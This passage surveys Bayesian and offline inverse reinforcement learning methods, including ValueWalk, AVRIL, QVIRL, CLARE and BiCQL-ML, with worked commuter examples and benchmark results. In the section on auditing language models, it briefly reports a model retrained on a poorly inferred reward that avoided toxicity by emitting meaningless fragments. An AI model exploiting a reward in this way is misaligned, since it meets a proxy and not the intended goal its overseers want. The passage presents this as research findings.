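The experiments partly support the argument. In gridworlds (simulated grids of squares that an agent moves between) with 576 and 1,024 states, MAP estimation gave more accurate rewards and better policies than the posterior mean in every comparison where the prior matched the distribution that generated the rewards. With a uniform prior, MAP's reward estimates were less accurate in all four comparisons, but its policies were better in three.

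A single estimate also discards the uncertainty that a Bayesian analysis is meant to capture. For the commuter, the MAP estimate is r = 2, which leaves out the one-in-seven chance that the commuter is indifferent.

### ValueWalk: computing rewards from Q-values

Evaluating a candidate reward is slow because the likelihood depends on Q-values, and finding those means solving the Q-value equation from the first section. Going the other way takes a single calculation for each state and action:

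r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

If an agent can stay in one state forever and earn 1 per step, with γ = 0.9 and no better option, the Q-value of staying is 10. Recovering the reward from that Q-value takes one calculation, 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. To compute the Q-value from the reward, a standard algorithm starts at 0 and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, giving 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and needs 44 rounds to come within 0.1 of the answer. In larger problems, each round covers all states and actions, and a sampler has to repeat all the rounds for thousands of candidate rewards.

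*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this asymmetry in a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes a set of Q-values, computes the matching rewards, and multiplies the prior probability of the rewards by the likelihood of the demonstrations given the Q-values. A further factor corrects for how the conversion from Q-values to rewards stretches or compresses the space, though leaving it out made little difference in practice. Because every step is a simple formula, ValueWalk can compute the slope of the posterior and use it to make long moves to other plausible sets of Q-values, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

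On a grid of 9 states, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced statistically indistinguishable posteriors. ValueWalk took 0.20 seconds per effective sample (the equivalent of one independent draw), and PolicyWalk took 0.86. On 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds and PolicyWalk 246, so 1,000 effective samples would take 13 minutes with ValueWalk and nearly three days with PolicyWalk. A version of PolicyWalk that used ValueWalk's Hamiltonian sampler took 18 seconds per effective sample. The Hamiltonian sampler therefore accounts for a 13-fold speed-up, and working with Q-values for a further 24-fold.

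In the small grid, the full posterior also allowed for a mildly negative reward at the goal square, but only in combination with negative rewards elsewhere. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so an agent may head there because it wants to reach the goal or because it wants to get away from everything else.

ValueWalk can handle continuous states, such as the position and speed of a simulated lunar lander, by sampling the parameters of a function that computes Q-values. Each run took 2 to 19 hours.

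### AVRIL: a faster approximation

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a convenient family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar applied this idea in a method called AVRIL, described in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), three years before ValueWalk. They wanted to avoid three restrictions of earlier Bayesian methods: rewards that were weighted sums of hand-picked features, a finite number of states, and the need to solve the decision problem for every candidate reward.

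AVRIL trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean and a variance for the reward, which define a normal distribution q, and the other outputs Q-values. For each recorded step from (s, a) to (s′, a′), training maximises

log π(a | s) − KL(q, prior) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′) )

The first term favours Q-values that predict the demonstrator's action. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, so the second term keeps the reward distribution near the prior. The expression in the last brackets is the reward that the Q-values imply for this step. The last term pushes the reward distribution to make that reward likely, and λ controls how strongly.

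AVRIL needs only the recorded steps and trains in minutes. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to intensive-care records, where the actions were daily decisions about ventilation and antibiotics. It predicted physicians' decisions on unseen patients more accurately than the other offline methods they tested, and the reward it inferred for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average. Nobody knows the physicians' true reward, so the test could not show whether AVRIL's uncertainty about the reward was right.

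Later tests suggest that it often isn't. AVRIL learns only one set of Q-values, and the last term ties the rewards to that set. The reward distribution therefore leaves out the uncertainty about the Q-values, so it can be far too narrow. On the 9-state grid, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues found that AVRIL gave extremely low probability to the true rewards of both the goal and a hazard. Its estimate of the hazard's reward had barely moved, because the demonstrator never went there. A method with access to the dynamics can learn from such avoidance, because the dynamics show that a different move would have led to the hazard.

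The result also depends heavily on λ. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) ran a version of AVRIL with known dynamics on a similar grid. It essentially returned the prior with λ = 0.1, and nearly all the uncertainty vanished with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was still below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found AVRIL's uncertainty estimates unreliable for deciding which demonstrations to request. All three critical papers share a lead author, who also developed the competing methods, but AVRIL's design, and not just their experiments, implies that its posterior is too narrow.

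### QVIRL: approximating the posterior over Q-values

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues combined AVRIL's speed with ValueWalk's treatment of Q-values. Their method, QVIRL, works as follows.

1. **Describe the uncertain Q-values.** For any state and action, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with a short list of numbers called an embedding. Pairs with similar embeddings have strongly correlated Q-values. The correlations matter because choices leave the overall level of a state's Q-values open, so the errors in one state tend to move together.

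2. **Convert them to rewards.** The conversion requires the highest Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several normal variables is not itself normal. QVIRL uses an approximation from 1961 that takes the maximum of two variables at a time and replaces each result with a normal variable of matching mean and variance. The reward then has a normal distribution too. With one next state, its variance is

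   Var(r) = Var(Q) − 2γ Cov(Q, V′) + γ² Var(V′)

   where V′ is the highest Q-value in the next state and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together.

3. **Score the demonstrations.** QVIRL averages the Boltzmann probabilities over the uncertain Q-values, again with an approximate formula. For two actions whose Q-values differ by m on average, with standard deviation s, the probability of choosing the better one is about

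   1 / (1 + exp(−βm / √(1 + 3β²s²/π²)))

With β = 1, m = 1 and s = 0, this gives the commuter's earlier figure of 73 per cent. If s is 2, the prediction falls to 66 per cent.

4. **Improve the fit.** Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable while keeping the distribution over rewards close to the prior. Then it repeats the cycle.

QVIRL represents uncertainty about Q-values as well as rewards, so an analyst can also use it to derive risk-averse policies or choose which demonstrations to request next.

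### Does the posterior contain the truth as often as it should?

A posterior is calibrated if its 90 per cent intervals contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested calibration on 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. They drew each square's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and gave each method five demonstrations of five steps each from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 2. They used ValueWalk's samples as the reference for the exact posterior, and tuned AVRIL's λ on separate gridworlds to match that reference.

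| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Return of the resulting policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

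AVRIL's intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, and the policy that was best for its average reward did worse than acting at random. QVIRL came close to ValueWalk on every measure.

A method can be well calibrated without learning much from the demonstrations. One that ignored them and returned the prior would also have covered the true reward 90 per cent of the time here, because the true rewards came from that prior. Its log density would have been about −2.52, only slightly below the scores of ValueWalk and QVIRL, so most of the two methods' uncertainty about individual squares remained. This is unsurprising, because 25 recorded steps can cover at most 25 of the 64 squares. Even so, the methods learned enough to get about three-quarters of the way from random to optimal behaviour.

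The test was also favourable because the analyst's assumptions were all true. The prior matched the real distribution of rewards, the demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule, and the methods used the correct β and dynamics. The test shows that QVIRL approximates the Bayesian answer well, but not that 90 per cent intervals would contain a real person's reward 90 per cent of the time.

### From gridworlds to Atari games

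QVIRL is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to learn from raw pixels. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues trained it on 20 demonstrations of each of two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. They compared it with behavioural cloning, AVRIL and IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of soft Q-values. The table shows each method's average game score and the log-likelihood it gave to the expert's actions in demonstrations held back from training.

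| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and was confidently wrong about the expert's next action much less often. Its predictions were still poor. Both games have six actions, so guessing uniformly would give a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action, and every method did worse than that if the reported figures are averages per action. The experiment therefore shows that QVIRL can be trained at this scale, but not whether its uncertainty remains accurate. No method can compute an exact posterior for these games to check it against.

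### What each method needs to know

The gridworld test gave every method the dynamics, which an analyst with only a log does not know. The methods differ in how well they work without this information.

| Method | Result | Knowledge of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | Samples from the posterior | Must know them |
| MAP estimation | One reward | Must know them |
| ValueWalk | Samples from the posterior | Known, estimated, or replaced by recorded steps |
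| AVRIL | Approximate posterior over rewards only | Recorded steps are enough |
| QVIRL | Approximate posterior over rewards and Q-values | Known, or replaced by recorded steps, preferably with extra data |

When ValueWalk or QVIRL works from recorded steps alone, it replaces the average over possible next states with the one state that followed. This is exact if an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, and crude otherwise. The recorded steps also provide no information about actions that nobody took. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues therefore recommend training QVIRL with additional steps from the same environment, which need not come from the expert. They can come from a random policy, an older dataset, or trying out the learned policy, but only the older dataset is an option offline. The strongest calibration results thus come from an easier setting than offline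 IRL.

### Posteriors over what a language model optimises

The dynamics hardly matter for language models if one treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, because there is then no next state to predict. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapted AVRIL's objective to the data used to train these models on human preferences. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian posterior to investigate what a trained model is optimising.

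They began with models whose objective they knew. Using reinforcement learning, they trained small language models to avoid text that a classifier rated as toxic. For each prompt, they paired a response from the trained model with one from the original model. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = θ·φ, where φ is the language model's own numerical representation of the text and θ is the set of unknown weights. The probability that the trained model's response o⁺ is preferred to the original's response o⁻ is then

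P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)]))

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with α in place of β. The trained model never chose between the two responses, so the preference is a modelling assumption. The researchers put a normal prior on the weights and fitted a variational posterior in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's response in 75 per cent of pairs, and the predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, it was higher in 77 per cent of pairs. On a second task, where the known objective was helpfulness, the figure was about 73 per cent for both models.

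The most informative test used the inferred reward to retrain the original model. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which shows that a reward can distinguish the two sets of responses fairly well and still be unsafe to optimise. With the rewards from later rounds, the model wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as when it was trained on the classifier itself.

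Bou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the posterior becoming narrower. In one comparison, five rounds gave a far narrower posterior than a single round, but almost the same accuracy on pairs (75.2 against 76.0 per cent). But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five batches. If both versions used the same data, the difference in width comes from the approximation. If the single round used less data, we should expect some narrowing even if the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

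A similar caution applies to their finding that uncertainty about the reward correlates almost perfectly (0.989) with a text's distance from the training data. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, both its variance and that measure of distance grow with the size of the features. In a more demanding test, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some of the prompts. The variance of the reward separated the affected responses from the rest with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier, which was not designed for this purpose, scored below 0.6.

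## What goes wrong when the environment must be learned from the same recordings?

Most ways of inferring a reward need the dynamics, because the analyst has to know what the demonstrator's other options would have led to. When only a log is available, the usual solution is to work in two stages. The first stage fits the dynamics by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the transition probabilities that make the recorded transitions most probable:

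P̂ = argmax_P Σ log P(s′ | s, a), summed over the recorded triples (s, a, s′)

With few states and actions, this means counting, as in the earlier estimate of 0.55 for a fast crossing. The second stage holds P̂ fixed and searches for the reward that makes the demonstrator's actions most probable in an environment that behaves like P̂.

Counting recorded transitions gives no estimate for an action that nobody took. In larger problems, analysts fit neural networks, which output a prediction for every state and action, even those unlike anything in the log. Competent demonstrators make this problem worse because they avoid bad situations and so leave few records of them. A new policy may reach situations that are rare or absent in the data, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

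### How a false transition becomes a false preference

Suppose a ferry also runs to the commuter's workplace. The commuter values arriving early at 2, and the bridge is fast enough for this half the time. The ferry always breaks down halfway, which the commuter values at −10. With β = 1, the commuter takes the ferry about once in 80,000 mornings, so a log of 100 mornings contains 73 bridge trips, 27 ring-road trips and no ferry trips. The fitted model therefore has to extrapolate to the ferry. Suppose it predicts that the ferry always arrives early.

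A planner given the correct reward would now value the ferry at 2 and the bridge at 1, and would send the commuter to the ferry every morning. Researchers call this model exploitation. A planner searches for the highest value, so it tends to pick options whose value the model overestimates. The errors also compound over many steps, because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state.

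The false transition also damages the reward estimate. If the reward can depend only on early arrival, the analyst has to explain why the commuter never takes a boat that is always early. The maximum likelihood estimate for the value of early arrival is −0.83, so the analyst would conclude that the commuter dislikes being early. Even this best fit predicts a bridge share of only 31 per cent.

A more flexible reward, with a separate term for each route, would fit the log perfectly by adding a strong dislike of ferries. The estimated value of early arrival would then be correct, but the reward would include a preference that the commuter doesn't have. If a reliable boat replaced the ferry, the analyst would wrongly predict that the commuter would avoid it.

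### Penalising what the model does not know

The common remedy is pessimism, which penalises or avoids states and actions where the data give little support to the learned dynamics. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, built it into a two-stage method called Offline ML-IRL. The outer problem chooses reward parameters θ to make the demonstrator's actions likely:

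max_θ E[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The average here is over the demonstrator's real trajectories. The inner problem defines the policy π_θ as the best one in the learned environment P̂, after adding a penalty U and an entropy bonus H to the reward:

π_θ = argmax_π E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r_θ(sₜ, aₜ) + U(sₜ, aₜ) + H(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

U is zero or negative and is meant to be most negative where P̂ is least certain. Without U, this is the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1. Solving the inner problem from scratch for each candidate reward would be slow, so the algorithm alternates between one step of policy improvement in the learned environment and one update to the reward. The update raises the reward of what the demonstrator did and lowers the reward of what the simulated policy does.

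In the ferry example, a penalty of 2 on the ferry raises the estimated value of early arrival from −0.83 to 0.70. A penalty of 4 gives 1.63 and a penalty of 6 gives 1.93, close to the true value of 2.

However, the penalty represents the analyst's ignorance, and the inner problem treats it as the demonstrator's. The commuter knows what each route does. Suppose the analyst also penalises the ring road by 0.5 because it has fewer records than the bridge. Part of the commuter's preference for the bridge is then mistaken for caution about the ring road, and the estimated value of early arrival falls to about 1, even when the ferry is excluded.

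The penalty can also persist however much data the analyst collects. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues trained several neural networks to predict the next state with a normal distribution, and based the penalty on the largest spread any of them predicted. That spread includes randomness in the environment, which more data won't remove. A bridge crossing is always equally likely to be fast or jammed, so the bridge would keep its penalty. If we code a fast crossing as 1 and a jam as 0, the variance is 0.25. Using that as the penalty would raise the estimate from 2 to about 2.5.

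### What the guarantee covers

The demonstrator's trajectories come from the real environment and the simulated ones from P̂, so the algorithm can only maximise an approximation L̂ of the true log-likelihood L. Zeng and colleagues bound the difference:

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ C γ / (1 − γ) × E[ Σ_s′ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| ]

The average on the right is over the state-action pairs in the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and C is a constant that limits how large the values can get. The data therefore need to cover only the state-action pairs the demonstrator visits, not the whole environment. The number of recorded transitions needed to get within ε of the best likelihood grows with 1/ε² and with γ²/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by at least 121. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, any point where the exact gradient of L̂ is zero is a global optimum.

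This guarantee doesn't rule out the mistake about the ferry. If the commuter never takes the ferry, the theorem requires no ferry data, but it only compares the estimate with the best reward for the learned, penalised environment. Without a penalty, that reward is the false −0.83. If the commuter follows the exponential rule exactly, every action has a nonzero probability, so the ferry counts as visited. The theorem then requires many ferry records, and each would take about 80,000 mornings to collect.

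Zeng and colleagues also show that the recovered policy is close to the demonstrator's if some reward reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in the penalised environment. Even then, the recovered reward may differ from the demonstrator's, because many different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

The experiments used three simulated robots from a standard offline benchmark, with 5,000 expert demonstrations each. The dynamics model learned from an additional dataset, taken from a half-trained policy ("medium"), that policy's whole training history ("medium-replay"), or a mixture of half-trained and expert behaviour ("medium-expert"). The table gives each resulting policy's score as a percentage of the expert's. CLARE is another pessimistic method, and ValueDICE imitates the expert without inferring a reward.

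| Robot | Further data | Offline ML-IRL | CLARE | ValueDICE | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 70 | 86 | 88 | 80 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 87 | 82 | 88 | 80 |
| Hopper | Medium-expert | 95 | 95 | 88 | 80 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium | 63 | 7 | 9 | 37 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium-replay | 76 | 4 | 9 | 37 |
| Half-cheetah | Medium-expert | 92 | 5 | 9 | 37 |
| Walker | Medium | 74 | 4 | 59 | 43 |
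| Walker | Medium-replay | 74 | 5 | 59 | 43 |
| Walker | Medium-expert | 78 | 18 | 59 | 43 |

ValueDICE and behavioural cloning used only the expert demonstrations, so their scores don't change with the further data. Offline ML-IRL did best in all six half-cheetah and walker settings, and its scores were highest when the further data included expert behaviour, as the theory suggests. On the hopper with medium data, it did worse than all three alternatives, although its results varied a lot between runs.

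These scores are from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since used the same benchmark to test methods that estimate the reward and the dynamics together. The scores also measure the policy, not the reward. A second experiment came closer to testing the reward. Zeng and colleagues took the reward learned with the medium-expert data, used it to label the medium-replay data, and trained a new policy on the result. This policy performed about as well as one trained by running the whole method on the medium-replay data.

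### CLARE: trusting some records more than others

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, put the pessimism into the reward instead of adding a separate penalty. Their method also learns the dynamics first, and then alternates between improving a policy in the learned environment and updating the reward to reduce

Z E_sim[r] − E_demo[r] − E_data[w r] + Z ψ(r)

The first term lowers the reward of whatever the simulated policy does, and the second raises the reward of what the demonstrator did. The third covers all the recorded data, including data from weaker demonstrators, and weights each record by w(s, a), which depends on how reliable the dynamics model is for that state and action. The function ψ keeps the rewards from growing too large, and Z is 1 plus the average weight.

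In practice, the analyst sets a threshold for the model's uncertainty. CLARE gives expert records above the threshold a negative weight that exactly cancels their influence, then spreads the lost influence evenly over all records below it, expert or not. Suppose an expert log has 70 bridge trips, 20 ring-road trips and 10 ferry trips, and only the ferry trips are above the threshold. CLARE then aims for a policy that takes the bridge 78 per cent of the time and the ring road 22 per cent. If the analyst adds 100 ring-road trips by other drivers, the target changes to 74 per cent for the bridge and 26 per cent for the ring road.

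The justification is a bound on how much worse the learned policy π can do than the expert, for rewards between −1 and 1:

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × E_π[ TV(P, P̂) ] + 2 TV(d̂_π, d̂_E) + 2 TV(d̂_E, d_E)

J is the return multiplied by 1 − γ, and TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The first term is the model's error where π goes in the learned environment. The second is how far π's occupancy measure d̂_π is from the recorded expert's, d̂_E, and the third is how far d̂_E is from the expert's true occupancy measure, d_E. A policy therefore does well if it stays close to the expert and within the region where the model is accurate. Yue and colleagues derive the weights that minimise this bound, but these depend on the model's true error, which is unknown offline. Their experiments used the networks' predicted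 spread instead, which has the same drawback as before.

With 10,000 recorded steps per task, CLARE had the highest score in 11 of 12 settings. AVRIL, the fast Bayesian approximation, scored below 200 on the walker and the hopper in every setting, while CLARE scored between about 1,900 and 5,000. Yue and colleagues also tested a simpler combination of maximum entropy IRL and an existing pessimistic planner, which scored between −525 and 114. They present this as evidence that a pessimistic planner alone is not enough. But Offline ML-IRL also relies on a pessimistic planner and did well, so the failure may have more to do with that particular combination.

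The two papers' results for CLARE differ widely. With medium data, Yue and colleagues report scores of 4,889 on the half-cheetah and 3,613 on the walker, while Zeng and colleagues report 841 and 237 for the same method. On the hopper, Yue and colleagues report the lower score, 2,135 against 3,015. They used equal amounts of expert and medium data. Zeng and colleagues used a much larger share of non-expert data, and they argue that CLARE then imitates the mixture instead of the expert. The weighting rule makes this plausible for the half-cheetah and the walker, though it doesn't explain the hopper. The influence that CLARE moves away from the expert's own records equals the share of those records above the threshold, so a strict threshold and a large pool of other data leave little of the expert's behaviour in the target.

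The threshold therefore matters a great deal. In a test with expert data only, stricter thresholds worked better, but the effect varied between tasks, and Yue and colleagues tuned the threshold for each one. Tuning is easy in a simulator, where one can try out the resulting policy, but an analyst who has only a log can't try it out.

### BiCQL-ML: pessimism without a dynamics model

*BiCQL-ML*, from November 2025, avoids fitting the dynamics and uses the recorded next states directly. It alternates between learning Q-values for the current reward and updating the reward. The Q-values have to satisfy the soft Q-value equation on the recorded steps while keeping down a second quantity, which the analyst multiplies by a chosen strength α:

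log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)) − Q(s, a)

This term comes from a method called conservative Q-learning. It lowers the values of all actions in a state and raises the value of the recorded one, so actions missing from the data can't acquire high values by accident. The reward update then fits r(s, a) to

Q(s, a) − γ log Σ_b exp(Q(s′, b))

which is the reward that the Q-values imply for the recorded step.

The pessimistic term also serves to infer the reward, because it equals minus the log-probability of the recorded action under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If α were 0 and the Q-values fitted the current reward exactly, the update would return that reward unchanged, so all the information about what the demonstrator prefers enters through the pessimistic term. This makes the method simple, but it means the same term controls both caution and inference. If the dataset includes weaker demonstrators,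 the term raises the value of their actions too.

The convergence proof assumes that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together, so the algorithm can settle on only one reward. This assumption fails when the reward is fully flexible, because many rewards then produce the same policy and the updates would leave each of them unchanged. The proof can apply only if the form of the reward already rules out this ambiguity.

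In experiments on four simulated robots, with a single expert trajectory, the method did better than behavioural cloning, ValueDICE and an adversarial imitation method on three robots. ValueDICE was slightly better on the half-cheetah. *BiCQL-ML* doesn't include comparisons with Offline ML-IRL or CLARE, so these results can't show whether avoiding a dynamics model is an advantage. The author evaluated the reward by training a policy on it inside the simulator. This is a reasonable test of the reward, but an offline analyst would not have access to the simulator.

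### What partial data can establish

An analyst can avoid relying on a penalty to choose one reward by asking which conclusions hold whatever happens in the unrecorded parts of the environment. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove that when the data leave gaps, no algorithm can in general learn the feasible reward set, even from unlimited recordings. They show that an algorithm can instead learn an inner set of rewards that are feasible under every version of the dynamics that agrees with the data, and an outer set of rewards that are feasible under at least one. The true feasible set always lies between these two sets, and no algorithm can learn a tighter pair.

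Suppose the commuter now chooses optimally and takes the bridge every morning. The bridge is fast half the time, and other drivers' records show that the ring road never gets anyone to work early. In this version the ferry doesn't break down, but nobody has recorded a trip on it, so its probability q of arriving early could be anything from 0 to 1. Let x be the value of arriving early and f the commuter's dislike of boats. A reward is feasible if 0.5x ≥ 0 and 0.5x ≥ qx − f. With x = 2 and f ≥ 1, both conditions hold for every q, so those rewards are in the inner set. With x = 2 and f = 0.5, the reward is feasible only if q is at most 0.75, so it is in the outer set but not the inner one. Rewards with negative x are in neither set.

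With a finite log, the dynamics are also uncertain where data do exist. Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms: IRLO, which uses the estimated probabilities as they are, and PIRLO, which allows for every set of probabilities within a margin of error. If 40 of 73 crossings were fast, IRLO would treat a dislike of 0.90 as enough to guarantee feasibility when x = 2, although the correct figure is 1. With a 95 per cent interval for the chance of a fast crossing, the same calculation requires a dislike of 1.13. With high probability, therefore, PIRLO's inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains all of them. Its bound on the data required has an extra term that grows with the sixth power of the number of steps in an episode. Checking whether a given reward belongs to either set is fast, so an analyst could use PIRLO to test the output of another IRL method.

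The conclusions are weakest when the log contains only a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in the inner set then gives the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. The inner set therefore excludes rewards that would explain someone who gives up immediate reward for a later benefit, such as a commuter who walks to a distant station to catch a faster train. A method that used only the inner set would be close to behavioural cloning. Records of what happens after the other actions can remove this restriction, even if they come from people who choose badly.

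Membership in a set is all or nothing, so in 2025 Lazzati and colleagues extended their graded score to offline data. The score is the demonstrator's shortfall under a candidate reward. They show that missing data can leave it completely open, using an example with two environments that the log cannot distinguish. The same reward has a shortfall of 0 in one and 1 in the other. They therefore compute the lowest and highest shortfall over all dynamics that agree with the data. For the commuter who always takes the bridge, this gives:

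| Value of arriving early | Dislike of boats | Lowest shortfall | Highest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both middle rewards are undecided, but the range shows how much is at stake in each case. The amount of data needed grows with the number of states and is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest recorded action. So far the guarantee covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't apply to the simulated robots researchers used to test the penalties.

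### Can averaging over plausible dynamics replace pessimism?

The evidence against explicit pessimism comes from ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the log includes rewards. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the objection with a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The data show that the first machine pays out half the time and contain nothing about the second. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine. A Bayesian agent considers many possible payout rates for the second, tries it briefly, and keeps playing it if it proves better. If the second machine pays out 90 per cent of the time, trying it for ten rounds and then staying with it raises the expected wins from 50 to 90. If it pays out 10 per cent of the time, trying it for ten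 rounds and then returning to the first machine lowers the expected wins from 50 to 46.

Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to larger problems. It trains an ensemble of dynamics models, treats each as equally likely to be true, and learns a policy with a memory that can infer during use which model fits. Across 33 datasets it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on 7. It uses the models' uncertainty only to decide when to stop a simulated trajectory, which often runs for hundreds of steps. Its advantage was greatest on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. Expert demonstrations are usually high in quality and narrow in coverage, so the benefit may be smaller for IRL.

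Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, agree that planning for the single worst model is too cautious, but they keep some pessimism. Their method draws several dynamics models, selects those that give an action the lowest values, and averages these values with more weight on the lower ones. If three selected models value an action at 1, 0 and −1, a plain average gives 0, the worst case gives −1, and their weighting formula at a moderate setting gives −0.58. This method also achieved leading results on standard benchmarks, so the 2026 evidence supports reducing pessimism but doesn't show that removing it entirely is best.

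Neither set of experiments tests reward inference, in which the analyst observes no rewards. Both methods learn from logs that include rewards, and NEUBAY's policy also observes rewards while in use, which is how it learns that the second machine is better.

Averaging could still help if it is done in the likelihood. Suppose the analyst finds it equally plausible that the ferry always arrives early and that it always breaks down. If it always arrived early, a commuter who values early arrival at 2 would take it on two mornings out of three. A hundred mornings without a ferry trip would therefore be strong evidence that it always breaks down. A two-stage method can't use this evidence to learn the dynamics, because it fixes them before analysing the commuter's choices. The inference depends on the commuter knowing how the ferry behaves.

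## What if the demonstrator is mistaken about how the world works?

The commuter must know how the ferry behaves for a log without ferry trips to be evidence that it breaks down. Suppose the operator repaired the ferry last year and it now always arrives early, but the commuter never heard about the repair. The log would still show no ferry trips. An analyst who knew about the repair and assumed that the commuter did too would conclude that the commuter dislikes boats or being early.

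Most of the methods described so far assume that the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics match either the true dynamics or the analyst's estimate of them. Without this assumption, the analyst has to infer both what the demonstrator wants and what the demonstrator believes from the same choices.

### Why choices alone cannot separate wants from beliefs

A commuter who takes the bridge on 73 per cent of mornings might value a fast crossing at r = 2 and think the bridge is fast half the time, or value it at r = 4 and think the bridge is fast a quarter of the time. If the city publishes accurate figures showing that the bridge is fast half the time, the first commuter carries on as before, while the second raises the share of bridge mornings to 88 per cent. If instead a tunnel opens that is always fast and charges a toll worth 1.5, the first commuter does better on the bridge (worth 1)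 than in the tunnel (worth 0.5), while the second does better in the tunnel (worth 2.5) than on the bridge (actually worth 2). An assistant that assumed accurate beliefs would recommend the bridge to both.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the problem is general. Take any reward r and believed dynamics P, with values V. Replace P with any other dynamics P′, and change the reward to

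r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ [P′(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

Every Q-value stays the same, so the behaviour does too. For the commuter, lowering the believed chance of a fast crossing from 0.5 to 0.25 takes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 off the value of the bridge, and the formula adds 0.5 back as a reward for taking the bridge. This gives a third explanation of the log, in which the commuter values a fast crossing at 2, underestimates the chance of getting one on the bridge, and likes the bridge for its own sake.

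This ambiguity is much larger than the one that remains when the dynamics are known. In the earlier problem with 10 states and 4 actions, there were 10 degrees of freedom with known dynamics. Subjective dynamics add another 360, because each of the 40 state-action pairs has nine free probabilities.

### Estimating the reward and the dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, defined a problem with three unknowns: the reward, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, and the true dynamics. Their method, SERD, adjusts all three to maximise

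Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The policy π depends on the reward and the beliefs, and P stands for the true dynamics.

In their experiments, however, they set the demonstrator's beliefs equal to the true dynamics. A single set of transition probabilities then has to explain both what happened and what the demonstrator chose, so the choices provide information about transitions that nobody recorded. A two-stage method cannot make this inference about the ferry.

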